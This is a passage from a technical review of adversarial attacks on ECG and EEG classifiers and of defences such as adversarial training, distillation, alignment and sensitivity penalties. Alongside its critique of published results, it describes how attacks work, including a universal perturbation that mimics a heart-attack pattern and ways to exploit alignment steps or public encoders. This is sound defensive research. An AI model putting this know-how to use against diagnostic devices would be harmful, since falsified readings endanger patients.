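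Adversarial training with a K-step attack needs K + 1 gradient computations per batch, or 11 for a ten-step attack, compared with one for ordinary training. To protect accuracy on unaltered signals, developers often include the loss L on those signals and train on c · L(attacked) + (1 − c) · L(unaltered), which takes one more gradient computation. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) and *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram* (Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro, 2024) both use c = 0.5.

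Adversarial training can take less time than the number of gradient computations suggests. Eriksson and colleagues trained a network to recognise AF on 17,418 recordings from PTB-XL, using one consumer graphics card. Twenty epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training took 15 minutes. When the last ten epochs used a ten-step attack, the total rose to 40 minutes. An adversarial epoch therefore took about four times as long as an ordinary one, rather than the twelve times expected from counting gradients. Part of an ordinary epoch is probably spent on work that the attack does not repeat, such as loading data.

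Jia and Liao's objection to this added training time in *CPR* seems exaggerated for a network that trains in 40 minutes, although it would be stronger for a model trained on millions of recordings. Some versions of adversarial training are faster, including one that uses every gradient twice, to improve the attack and to update the model. Shao and colleagues decided against that version because they trained with the SAP attack, whose intermediate perturbations are rougher than the final one.

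### One lead and twelve leads

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, trained ensembles of three networks and averaged their outputs. Each network had 80 epochs of ordinary training, which took about six hours. For the adversarially trained ensemble, each network then trained for two more hours on signals attacked with PGD, at ε = 10 for PhysioNet 2017 and ε = 0.025 for CPSC 2018. The two ε values are on different scales because Wiedeman and Wang rescaled the CPSC signals to run from −1 to 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

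| Dataset | PGD budget in the test | Ordinary ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2017 (one lead, four classes) | no attack | 83.82 | 83.35 |
| | ε = 10 | 66.82 | 78.55 |
| | ε = 50 | 2.81 | 53.34 |
| | ε = 75 | 1.41 | 25.79 |
| | ε = 100 | 0.82 | 9.61 |
| CPSC 2018 (twelve leads, nine classes) | no attack | 80.28 | 58.37 |
| | ε = 0.025 | 33.02 | 40.38 |
| | ε = 0.05 | 13.46 | 21.75 |
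| | ε = 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| | ε = 0.175 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

On PhysioNet 2017, the loss in clean accuracy is about four recordings out of 853. Under attack, the adversarially trained ensemble scores 78.55% at ε = 10, its training budget. At five times that budget (ε = 50), it scores 53.34%, a large improvement on the ordinary ensemble's 2.81%. However, 5,076 of the 8,528 recordings are normal by Shao and colleagues' count, so a program that always answered "normal" would score about 60% under any attack. The adversarially trained ensemble is well above that level at ε = 10 but falls below it at ε = 50, where it would be no use in a clinic.

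The PhysioNet ensemble did somewhat better against SAP than against PGD, with 59.20% at ε = 50 and 17.23% at ε = 100. The CPSC 2018 results don't allow a reliable comparison, because the published PGD and SAP figures for the adversarially trained ensemble are identical to two decimal places at all four budgets, in accuracy and three other measures. No other ensemble in the paper shows this pattern, and two different attacks are unlikely to produce it by chance. Someone may have copied one set of results into both places or run the same attack twice. Until someone reruns the test, the CPSC figures are best read as the result of one attack of uncertain type.

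Both sets of figures probably overstate robustness because the attacks were short. They took 20 steps and switched networks at each one, so each of the three networks supplied the gradient only six or seven times. (In two places Wiedeman and Wang describe the attack as aimed at a single network, which would make it weaker still.) The results for the ordinary CPSC ensemble also suggest that PGD stopped too early. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 13.46% under PGD but 7.51% under SAP. Every SAP perturbation fits within the PGD budget, so PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much if it runs for long enough.

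Wiedeman and Wang attribute the poor result on CPSC 2018 to the size of its recordings. A network of limited capacity has to trade off features that work well on ordinary signals against features that an attacker cannot easily change. A CPSC recording, padded to 48 seconds, holds 288,000 values, compared with 18,000 for a PhysioNet recording. It therefore needs a far more complicated decision boundary, which takes a larger network and longer training to fit. Yet the CPSC networks had the same architecture as the PhysioNet ones, apart from their inputs and outputs, and the same two extra hours of training.

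The choice of budget is another possible explanation. Attacks at the CPSC training budget cut the ordinary ensemble's accuracy by 47 points, while those at the PhysioNet training budget cut it by 17, so the CPSC networks trained against a much more damaging attack. Eriksson and colleagues found that training on PTB-XL with a budget of 0.05 rather than 0.01 gave more robustness against large perturbations but lower clean performance. Training the CPSC ensemble at a smaller budget, and separately with a larger network, would show which explanation matters more.

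### Adding distillation

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. The first network learns from the ordinary labels, then gives each training ECG a set of probabilities, such as 70% normal, 25% AF and 5% other. The second network learns to reproduce these probabilities, called soft labels. Developers first used distillation to compress large networks into small ones, but defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and divides their scores by a "temperature", T, before converting them to probabilities. It had already failed to protect image classifiers because a high temperature mainly shrinks the gradients an attacker follows, which stops only weak attacks.

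Shao and colleagues combined distillation with adversarial training in what they called adversarial distillation training. They train one network on the true labels and a second on the first network's soft labels. Both are trained on an equal mix of unaltered ECGs and ECGs attacked with SAP, here run with five steps of PGD and five more with smoothing. The best results came with a temperature of T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Any benefit over plain adversarial training must therefore come from the soft labels, not the temperature.

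They tested a 13-layer network on PhysioNet 2017 and trained it five times with each method. The attacks used up to 20 steps of PGD, or up to 40 with smoothing, many more than in training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for fixed attacks, which are computed on the undefended network, and for attacks computed on the defended network itself.

| Training method | SAP computed on the undefended network | SAP computed on the defended network | PGD computed on the defended network |
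|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.6 | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.3 | 82.7 | 81.2 |

Defensive distillation does fairly well in the first column but loses most of its gain in the second, whereas adversarial training loses only five points. This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training helps protect ECG classifiers even when the attacker knows about the defence. Adding distillation to adversarial training gains about two more points. Training runs varied by around half a point, so this improvement is probably real, but it requires training a second network adversarially, which roughly doubles the computation.

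Shao and colleagues tested the defended networks with white-box attacks that were adaptive in a basic sense, since they used the gradients of the model under test. That is a reasonable starting point for testing adversarial training, which adds no filter or detector for the attacker to get past. But Shao and colleagues used the same kind of attack in training and testing, and they report no random restarts or alternative loss function.

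They also varied the PGD budget from 5 to 25. Accuracy fell at first and then levelled off, which they took as a sign of robustness. However, their attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could move no sample by more than 20 units, whatever the budget. The levelling off is therefore at least partly due to this limit. When Wiedeman and Wang increased the step size along with the budget, accuracy kept falling.

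For a black-box test, Shao and colleagues used the boundary attack, a decision-based attack that starts from an ECG of another class. They generated 250 to 300 attacked ECGs against each of five undefended networks, then tested the defended networks on them. Every defence scored between 88% and 92%, including defensive distillation, so the results do not separate weak defences from strong ones. They did not run the attack on the defended networks because it would always end with a misclassified ECG, but they could have measured how large a change it needed, which is the useful result of a boundary attack.

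A flaw in the data preparation affects all of these scores. To balance the classes, Shao and colleagues doubled the AF recordings and repeated the noise recordings five times before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same recording can therefore appear in both sets, which makes rare classes look easier to classify than they are. Splitting the data first may well leave the ranking of the methods unchanged, but it could lower the scores.

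### Training against a universal attack

Jia and Liao introduced the universal attack SCAR in a preprint in December 2025. It works like PGD, except that it uses gradients from many patients' ECGs to build a single perturbation. At each step it removes frequencies above 15 Hz from the gradient, smooths it over a 50-millisecond window and adds the result to the perturbation. It then clips the perturbation to 0.1 mV on the limb leads and lead V1, and to 0.2 mV on the other chest leads.

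The limits are this loose because Jia and Liao want a clinician to see the change and mistake it for a sign of disease. In their tests, 90.2% of the successful attacks led the model to report a heart attack. The perturbation imitated a raised ST segment (the part of the trace after the main spike), a classic sign of a heart attack.

Jia and Liao's perturbation changed 82.46% of the answers of the network they computed it on. It transferred to a second type of network in 58.09% of cases, and to a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers in 30.95%. They then trained three defended models, one on projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, one on SCAR and one on both. The PGD-trained model had 90.2% robustness against SCAR, but the SCAR-trained model had 2.98% against PGD, slightly worse than the 4.1% of an undefended model. The model trained on both also reached 90.2%, with a clean accuracy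 of 71.2%.

A model that classifies 71.2% of unaltered recordings correctly is very unlikely to classify 90.2% of attacked ones correctly. The 90.2% is more likely the share of answers that the attack left unchanged. If the attack changed right and wrong answers equally often, the model would still classify about 64% of the attacked recordings correctly. The figure 90.2% also appears for three different quantities: the share of successful attacks that ended in a heart-attack diagnosis, the robustness of the PGD-trained model and the robustness of the hybrid. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to wait for a replication.

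The larger problem is that Jia and Liao do not say whether they recomputed the perturbation v for each defended model. If they reused the one from the undefended network, the 90.2% measures only how badly a fixed attack transfers. The undefended hybrid network kept 69% of its answers when attacked with the original network's perturbation, simply because its architecture was different. That perturbation changed 82% of the original network's answers but only 31% of the hybrid's, which shows how much an attacker can gain by computing the perturbation on the real target.

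This leaves several attacks untested. Someone who obtains the PGD-trained model could use public ECGs to compute a new v on it. An attacker could also look for a perturbation with a different shape against the SCAR-trained model, which was trained repeatedly on one fixed shape and may have learned to ignore only that one. An attacker with access to the recording could tailor a smooth change to it within SCAR's limits. With enough steps, this would be at least as strong as any universal attack, because the attacker could always use the universal perturbation instead.

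Wiedeman and Wang's results give some indication of what that last attack might achieve. If ε = 10 on PhysioNet 2017 means 0.01 mV, as Jia and Liao read it, then SCAR's lower limit of 0.1 mV corresponds to ε = 100. At that budget, SAP left Wiedeman and Wang's adversarially trained ensemble with 17% accuracy. The datasets and networks differ, so this doesn't predict how Jia and Liao's model would perform, but it suggests that 90.2% is an upper limit.

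Jia and Liao also suggest that noisy recordings can act as "implicit adversarial training". They cite a perturbation computed with the noisy Chapman-Shaoxing dataset that transferred badly, fooling a model on CPSC 2018 in only 8.41% of cases. This shows that the noisy data produced a weak attack, but they would have to attack the model trained on that data to show that it is robust.

### Adversarial training for small datasets and new hospitals

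Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, used adversarial training for another purpose, to find out whether it could make up for a smaller dataset. Their model is designed to detect weak pumping of the left ventricle in children, many of whom have congenital heart disease. A large US children's hospital supplied 124,265 ECGs for training, far more than most hospitals could collect.

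They made two changes to the usual loop. The first keeps the attacked signals plausible. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an ECG into a short code and reconstructs it, learns what children's ECGs look like. The attack changes the code instead of the voltages:

x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + δ),

where Enc is the compressing half and Dec the reconstructing half. Since the decoder has learned to produce ECGs, its output tends to stay close to something a heart could generate.

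The second change restricts the attack to ECGs near the decision boundary. At each iteration, the method computes the entropy of the model's prediction for each ECG, −Σ p · log p, and keeps the 30% with the highest values. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is highest at a prediction of 50% and close to zero at 99%. With 20 attack steps, attacking only this 30% cuts the average from 21 gradient computations per ECG to about six, plus the computation needed to rank the ECGs.

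Yang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one. Guessing scores 0.5. Training on a tenth of the data lowered the AUROC for moderate or worse dysfunction from 0.94 to 0.88, and adversarial training on the same tenth brought it to within 0.03 of the full-data model. The benefit was largest for children with pacemakers, whose ECGs are dominated by the device. For severe dysfunction in this group, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training on all the data. Attacking every ECG instead of only the uncertain ones gave 0.65, and attacking the voltages directly gave 0.63.

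All of these tests used unaltered ECGs, so they show that the method helps a model generalise from few examples, but not whether it withstands an attack. One reason to doubt that it does is that the model may have trained against very mild attacks. Each of the 20 steps changes an entry of the code by 0.001, so a search that starts at zero can move the entry by at most 0.02, although the stated limit is 0.5. An attacker could also alter the voltages directly, in ways that the decoder would never produce.

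Eriksson and colleagues found a similar benefit when they adapted a model to ECGs from another country. They trained on German ECGs from PTB-XL, continued the training on about 35,000 Brazilian recordings from the CODE-15% dataset, and tested on other Brazilian recordings. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds AF without raising many false alarms and has a maximum of 1. An ordinary model scored 0.685. The one adversarially trained at ε = 0.01 scored 0.732, higher than a model trained from the start on nine times as many Brazilian recordings. Training at ε = 0.05 brought no benefit (0.684). Again the final test used unaltered signals, so it does not show whether the robustness gained on German ECGs survived the further training.

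### Foundation models

The same uncertainty applies to ECG foundation models, which learn from large collections of recordings before hospitals or companies adapt them to particular tasks. Research in 2026 has mostly tested them against accidental problems rather than deliberate attacks. The review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) discusses robustness to noise, missing leads and differences between devices. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares several models by their internal representations and by how well they generalise across datasets from different continents.

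*TRACE* (September 2026) tests an ECG autoencoder, without adversarial training, on random noise, slow drift and two missing leads. Resistance to random noise is only weak evidence of resistance to an attack, even though the noise here, with a standard deviation one fifth of the signal's, seems large compared with the perturbations most attacks allow.

No one appears to have published a test of an adversarially trained ECG foundation model against an adaptive attack. Such a test is increasingly needed because attackers can use a public foundation model as a close substitute for any private model built on it. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies this threat for EEG, using attacks that transfer from public encoders to private models without querying the target.

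### Which attacks and budgets does the protection carry over to?

Protection carries over well between PGD and SAP at the same budget. Wiedeman and Wang trained on PGD, and their PhysioNet ensemble did slightly better against SAP than against PGD. This is expected, since PGD can make any change that SAP can. Transfer from SAP to PGD is less obvious, but Shao and colleagues trained on SAP, and their classifier scored only two points lower when tested against PGD instead.

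Training on SCAR gave no such protection against PGD. Smoothness alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because SAP is also smooth, though less so. A likelier reason is that SAP training computes a new perturbation for every recording and every batch, whereas a universal perturbation has the same shape for every patient. A developer who can train against only one kind of attack should therefore choose one that adapts to each recording.

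Adversarial training protects less well against attacks much larger than those used in training. The PhysioNet ensemble still benefited at five times its training budget but had lost most of its accuracy at ten times. The CPSC ensemble's accuracy fell to about 1% at six times. Training at a larger budget can protect against larger attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy, and the loss seems to be much greater for some 12-lead models. A developer should therefore first decide how large a change, in millivolts, a realistic attacker could make, then train and test at that size.

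Stronger attacks would probably lower all the robust accuracies reported here, because none of these ECG studies reports a test with the full AutoAttack set or many random restarts. A complete collapse on ECGs seems unlikely at perturbation budgets close to the one used in training, because PGD training held up in the re-tests on images.

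## Does adversarial training work for classifiers of brain signals?

Adversarial training makes EEG classifiers more robust to small changes. It can do so without lowering clean accuracy if the developers first bring recordings from different people and days to a common scale. The evidence is better than for ECGs in that two of the studies ran the full AutoAttack set, but weaker in that most tests assume the attacker alters the signal after it has been processed. Someone who alters it at the headset may be able to do more. Most of the work also comes from one group, Dongrui Wu's at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, so independent replication would help.

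### How EEG differs from ECG

Most of the studies use one of two tasks. In motor imagery, a person imagines moving a hand or a foot, and the classifier identifies which. In event-related potential tasks, letters or pictures flash past, and the classifier detects the brain's response to the one the person wants. Many brain-controlled spellers work this way. Each attempt at either task is called a trial.

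The brain activity of interest is weak compared with everything else the electrodes pick up. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (Chen, Wang and Wu, 2024) reports that an ordinary network recognised 61% of unaltered trials on a dataset with four imagined movements, where guessing gives 25%. Many trials must therefore lie close to the decision boundary. Adversarial training trains the network to give the same answer for all inputs near a trial, which is hard when the trial is close to the boundary.

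Each person also supplies few trials, between 240 and 3,300 in the five datasets of that study. On the four-movement dataset, the network learned from 288 trials per person. It could become robust to small changes in those trials without becoming robust to similar changes in new ones.

Brain signals differ greatly between people, and between sessions with the same person, so a decision boundary that leaves a wide margin around one session's trials may run through the next session's. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, attribute the poor performance of EEG classifiers on new users to these differences and to the weak signal.

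Finally, the networks are small. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, EEGNet, the usual choice, had 1,676 parameters and the largest network had 94,079. A small network is less able to learn a decision boundary that is both accurate and robust, which is also one explanation for the poor 12-lead ECG results.

### What ordinary adversarial training costs

Meng, Jiang and Wu's benchmark of EEG defences (*Future Generation Computer Systems*, 2023) is the baseline for later work. Chen and colleagues cite its main finding, that conventional robust training usually makes EEG classifiers noticeably less accurate on clean data.

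In their own results, adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of all three networks by three to five points on the four-movement dataset. The drop was smaller elsewhere, and on one event-related potential dataset, training at the smallest budget raised EEGNet's accuracy from 84.97% to 85.87%. These are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a program that always picks the most common class scores no better than guessing.

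### Aligning the recordings first

Alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT) rescales each session before the adversarial training begins. A trial is a table of numbers, X, with one row per electrode and one column per time point. ABAT averages the covariance of the session's N trials:

R̄ = (1/N) · Σ Xₙ Xₙᵀ.

The diagonal of R̄ holds the average power at each electrode, and the other entries show how strongly pairs of electrodes rise and fall together. ABAT then multiplies every trial by the inverse square root of this matrix:

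X̃ₙ = R̄^(−1/2) Xₙ.

With a single electrode, this step divides the signal by the square root of its average power. If the average power is 4 units on Monday and 16 on Tuesday, ABAT divides Monday's signal by 2 and Tuesday's by 4, and both days end up with an average power of 1. With many electrodes, it also removes the average correlations between them, so the average covariance of every session becomes the identity matrix. The step needs no labels, so it also works on a new session. When trials arrive one at a time, the system updates the average covariance, R̄, after each one.

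The rest of the training loop is standard, with FGSM or ten-step PGD applied to the aligned trials. In the tests, Chen and colleagues set the perturbation budget at 0.01 to 0.05 times the signal's standard deviation, or 0.1 to 0.5 µV for a channel with a standard deviation of 10 µV. The table gives EEGNet's balanced accuracy in per cent on the four-movement dataset.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
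|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not aligned | 60.78 | 35.64 | 7.32 | 0.94 |
| PGD at 0.01, not aligned | 55.99 | 48.28 | 33.71 | 20.95 |
| Ordinary, aligned | 69.79 | 57.46 | 34.49 | 18.45 |
| ABAT with PGD at 0.01 | 73.28 | 66.78 | 51.09 | 36.34 |
| ABAT with PGD at 0.05 | 67.48 | 64.74 | 59.19 | 53.00 |

The figures in the last row hardly depend on the attack. At ε = 0.05, the figure was 53.16% under FGSM, 53.15% under PGD and 53.00% under AutoAttack. If the training had merely masked the gradients, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack would probably have found errors that PGD missed. FGSM and PGD also gave nearly equal results, which suggests that the network is almost linear within budgets this small, so the results might differ at larger budgets.

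ABAT did not protect every network. In classifying six imagined movements, where guessing gives 17% accuracy, the best version of the largest network scored under 8% against attacks at ε = 0.05, while EEGNet scored 28%.

### Does it really raise both accuracies?

Alignment and adversarial training both contribute to ABAT's gain in clean accuracy. For EEGNet, alignment alone raised clean accuracy by nine points. Adversarial training added another three and a half points at ε = 0.01 but lowered accuracy by two at ε = 0.05. Chen and colleagues' claim that ABAT improved clean accuracy on this dataset at every training perturbation budget combines the two effects. Three of the six ABAT versions of EEGNet scored below the aligned network without adversarial training. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness remains, but it starts at a larger budget.

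Alignment alone is not a defence. On the six-movement dataset, it raised ordinary EEGNet's accuracy on clean trials from 29.52% to 32.71% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.01 from 16.61% to 9.21%. With ABAT, the same network reached 42.91% on clean trials and 38.23% under that attack.

The most likely explanation for the ten-point gain on clean trials is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, making the network less likely to memorise quirks of a small training set. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on a tenth of their paediatric ECGs. Two findings fit this explanation. The perturbation budget that gave the best clean accuracy tended to grow with the size of the network, as expected if larger networks need more regularisation. ABAT also helped at every training-set size that Chen and colleagues tried, whereas extra data without it raised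 clean accuracy but left the network easy to attack.

Alignment plausibly makes this regularisation safer, because once the sessions overlap, a margin around one day's left-hand trials is less likely to include another day's right-hand trials. But alignment is not always necessary, since adversarial training helped slightly without it in the event-related potential result.

### An attacker who comes before the alignment

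In the robustness tests, Chen and colleagues aligned the unaltered test trials and then computed the attack on the aligned versions. The attacker knew the network completely, and the perturbations did not have to pass through the alignment step. This models malicious software between the signal processing and the classifier, but not someone who alters the signal at the electrodes or on the wireless link.

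An attacker who alters the signals before alignment could do more with the same budget. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes each have a standard deviation of 10 µV and a correlation of 0.98. The difference between them has a standard deviation of only 2 µV. The attacker adds 0.5 µV to one and subtracts 0.5 µV from the other, which is 5% of each channel's standard deviation. Alignment magnifies the small difference between the channels until it is as large as the other components of the signal. This also magnifies the attack to 35% of each aligned channel's standard deviation, seven times the largest budget in the tests.

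How much harm this does depends on how much the network relies on such faint differences. This would be easy to test because alignment is a matrix multiplication, so the attacker only has to multiply the network's gradient by R̄^(−1/2) and apply the budget to the raw signal. Because of this multiplication, equal values of ε in the aligned and unaligned rows of the table allow different physical changes, so comparisons between those rows are approximate.

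An attacker could also target the matrix R̄. In live use it starts from the first trial alone, so altering the first few trials could distort the scaling of those that follow. Chen and colleagues simulated live use only with unaltered signals, and ABAT again improved accuracy on these.

### A model for people it has never seen

ABAT mainly trains and tests each classifier on the same person's data. SAFE, by Jia and colleagues, attempts the harder task of working for a new user without any calibration data. It uses federated learning to keep the raw recordings private. Each participant's computer trains a copy of the model on that person's EEG and sends only the parameters to a central server, which averages them.

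SAFE adds three things to this arrangement. It normalises signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of trials, instead of values stored during training. Each participant's computer trains on FGSM attacks with a size of 0.03 standard deviations. Before every update, the method shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and then undoes the shift, which favours solutions that tolerate small errors. The table shows what the parts contributed to classifying six imagined movements, measured by balanced accuracy (%) averaged over the attacks of each kind.

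| Added to ordinary federated training | No attack | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.53 | 10.28 | 26.20 |
| Adversarial training | 26.11 | 20.27 | 25.51 |
| Batch-by-batch normalisation | 42.27 | 12.94 | 40.85 |
| Both | 40.71 | 25.04 | 40.09 |
| All three parts | 41.86 | 27.75 | 41.32 |

Every row includes the alignment step from ABAT, applied to each person separately. Adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by nine points until the normalisation made up for it. Alignment is therefore not always enough to keep this loss small when the model has to work for someone whose data it wasn't trained on. The loss also varies by dataset, and adversarial training on pooled data did not lower clean accuracy on the four-movement recordings.

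The black-box results make the network look more robust than it is. With normalisation and no adversarial training, it lost less than two points of accuracy to black-box attacks with budgets of up to 0.1, yet white-box attacks with budgets of up to 0.05 cut its accuracy to 12.94%. Harmful changes therefore existed within the black-box budget, but the black-box attacks failed to find them. Both black-box methods search by repeatedly querying the model. Since its output for one trial depends on the other seven in the batch, the outputs may have been too erratic to guide the search.

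Jia and colleagues do not say whether their white-box attacks were computed through the alignment or accounted for how an altered trial shifts the batch statistics. An adaptive attack would do both and could alter all eight trials together.

### The network that does better under attack

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report much higher figures for a small convolutional network that classifies EEG spectrograms, pictures of how the signal's frequencies change over time. It classified 88.21% of unaltered inputs correctly, and 73.02% after an FGSM attack. The paper also lists accuracies of 100.00% at ε = 0.1, 99.99% at 0.3 and 99.94% at 0.5, apparently for a version trained on attacked inputs.

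The last figure cannot be a true robust accuracy. The pictures have brightness values from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 is again enough to turn every one of them the same grey, after which the classifier can do no better than chance. The attack probably leaked the correct labels. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and a network trained on such changes can learn to infer the label from them. Chowdhury and Hossain concede that the results "may appear unusually strong" and credit the spectrograms, consistent training and the averaging of ten models. But a standard network in the same comparison scored 47.66% on unaltered inputs and 99.44% under attack, which suggests that the high figure comes from the test rather than their design.

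The paper describes PGD as a second attack but reports no results for it. PGD would be a useful check because its changes are harder to read in this way. The paper's attacker alters the spectrogram directly, not the voltage signal it is computed from, so some of the altered spectrograms may not correspond to any possible EEG.

### Filters and sparse changes

ABAT and SAFE both train against changes that stay small at every sample. An attacker may prefer a different kind of limit. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, add nothing to the signal and instead replace each channel by a slightly altered mixture of all the channels. The mixture is a matrix W, the same for every trial, which minimises

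the average over trials of [ −L(f(WX), y) + α · (mean squared difference between WX and X) ].

The first term raises the classifier's loss, and the second keeps the filtered signal close to the original. A search finds the largest α that brings accuracy on held-out trials down to the level of guessing. With four movements to classify, the filter cut EEGNet's accuracy from 66.45% to 25.20%, whereas a random filter left it at 66.13%. The filter also cut the accuracy of an older method without a neural network from 60.02% to 25.00%. In tests on new people, a filter computed on EEGNet reduced a different network's accuracy to 26.28%, so the attacker does not need the target model.

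Meng and colleagues tested no defence against the filter. Alignment might incidentally help, because if the filter W stays on for a whole session, the average covariance changes from R̄ to W R̄ Wᵀ, and the alignment step cancels W except for a rotation of the channels. An attacker who knew this could look for a filter whose remaining rotation still causes errors, or switch the filter on for only some trials. Testing ABAT against both attacks would show how much protection remains.

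Sparse attacks change only a small part of the signal. SAGA, by Feng, Wang and Ding (2021), chooses a small set of channels and time points and runs a form of PGD only on those. Chowdhury and Hossain report that it lowered accuracy by 77.02% on average while altering 5% of the data. Changing 5% of the values by 0.22 standard deviations has the same ℓ2 size as changing all of them by 0.05, but it exceeds the per-sample budget more than fourfold. The published tests of ABAT and SAFE don't include such an attack. Large local changes may be easier to detect than to withstand. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) proposes combining detectors with robust models because detectors handle large changes better.

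### When the private model starts from a public one

Jia and colleagues stress SAFE's results under black-box attack because, they argue, real attackers seldom have complete access to a model. But the survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) reports that active learning, which picks the most informative queries, reduces the number of trials a black-box attacker needs. The attack in *SW-ProxyCE*, from August 2026, needs no queries.

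Its target is a private model that a developer has adapted from a public encoder, a network that turns EEG into a compact list of numbers. The attacker downloads the same encoder and collects 20 labelled trials per class from other people or an open dataset. The attack then takes four steps:

1. Run the labelled trials through the encoder, and rescale the outputs so that directions with a lot of random variation do not dominate.
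2. Average the outputs within each class to get a prototype of, say, "left hand".
3. Measure how similar the target trial is to each prototype, and treat these similarities as the scores of a classifier.
4. Take one FGSM step that lowers the probability of the correct class, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations.

Tests of this attack covered three general-purpose encoders and three tasks (motor imagery, emotion recognition and seizure detection). When the developer had trained only a final layer on top of the encoder, the attack lowered the private models' balanced accuracy by 31.78 points on average and overturned 60% of initially correct answers. When the developer had retrained the whole network, the figures were 14.02 points and 28%. An attack using labelled trials from one person in a different motor imagery dataset still lowered accuracy by 16.70 points on average. However, the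 attacker has to know the correct label of the trial, which in motor imagery means knowing what the user is trying to do.

The paper tests no purpose-built defence, but full retraining, the closest thing to one, roughly halved the damage. Alignment on its own gave no visible protection. Models based on a fourth encoder, which was built for motor imagery and used the same alignment step as ABAT, fell to between 5.63% and 10.57% even after full retraining.

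Keeping a model secret protects it much less than it seems to when the encoder is public, because the attacker already holds most of the parameters. White-box accuracy is a safer guide for such a system than accuracy against an attacker who can only query the model. Adversarial training has the advantage of not depending on secrecy, but it would probably have to change the encoder itself, since a robust final layer on a fragile encoder still receives distorted input. A direct test would be to retrain a public encoder with ABAT at a budget of 0.1 and then repeat the *SW-ProxyCE* attack on it.

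## Can a model be made robust without training on attacked signals?

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack on every batch, and on some 12-lead ECG and EEG data it lowers clean accuracy. Developers have therefore sought the same protection by penalising a network's sensitivity to changes in its input during training, building networks from parts that cannot amplify those changes, combining networks that fail in different ways, and training on randomly distorted signals. Penalising sensitivity has the best results on ECGs, roughly matching adversarial training under the same attacks. Most of the other gains either depend on adversarial training or were measured using attacks that did not suit the defence.

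### Penalising sensitivity

A small change to an ECG does harm when it moves the model's score a long way compared with the score itself. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks for ECG Signal Classification*, turned this comparison into a penalty. Most ECG networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, such a network only computes weighted sums. For a signal x, the score of the correct class y is therefore

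z_y = w_yᵀx + b_y,

where the weights w_y and the constant b_y depend on x. If the attacker's change δ is small enough to leave nearly all the units in the same state, it moves the score by about w_yᵀδ. When no sample may change by more than ε, this movement is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w_y‖₁. Dividing by the score gives the limit on the noise-to-signal ratio:

R = ε · ‖w_y‖₁ / |z_y|.

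In the linear model with 1,000 weights of 0.01 per millivolt, whose output an attacker could push from AF to normal, the absolute weights add up to 10 per millivolt. For a recording with a score of 0.15 and an attack budget of 0.02 mV, R = 0.02 × 10 / 0.15 = 1.33. The attacker can push the score past zero when R is above 1. If training produced weights with half that total and the recording still scored 0.15, R would fall to 0.67 and the attack would fail.

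Ma and Liang add β · log(1 + R) to the loss for every correctly classified signal, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the loss pushes the correct class's score towards 1 and the other scores towards 0, and adds a penalty if the correct class's score is not at least 1 higher than every other score.

They compared this with a Jacobian penalty, which other researchers had developed for images. It is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives ∂z_k/∂x_d over every class k and sample d. An attacker can raise the score of a wrong class instead of lowering that of the correct one. The Jacobian penalty restrains the scores of all classes, whereas R covers only the correct class. However, the sum of absolute weights in R is the exact worst case for a per-sample budget, and R treats a recording with a weak score as more vulnerable.

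The table shows the percentage accuracy of the convolutional networks under 100-step attacks computed on each defended network. The signals have a maximum amplitude of 1, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of that maximum. In CPSC 2018, where Ma and Liang scaled each lead separately, a budget of 0.01 would be 0.01 mV on a lead that peaks at 1 mV.

| Training | MIT-BIH, no attack | PGD at 0.1 | SAP at 0.1 | CPSC 2018, no attack | PGD at 0.01 | SAP at 0.01 |
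|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.83 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 79.56 | 0.44 | 55.33 |
| Adversarial | 91.17 | 64.74 | 73.80 | 82.67 | 63.56 | 70.22 |
| Jacobian penalty | 88.53 | 50.11 | 63.77 | 82.22 | 67.33 | 81.33 |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 93.33 | 72.36 | 85.39 | 83.33 | 67.33 | 82.22 |

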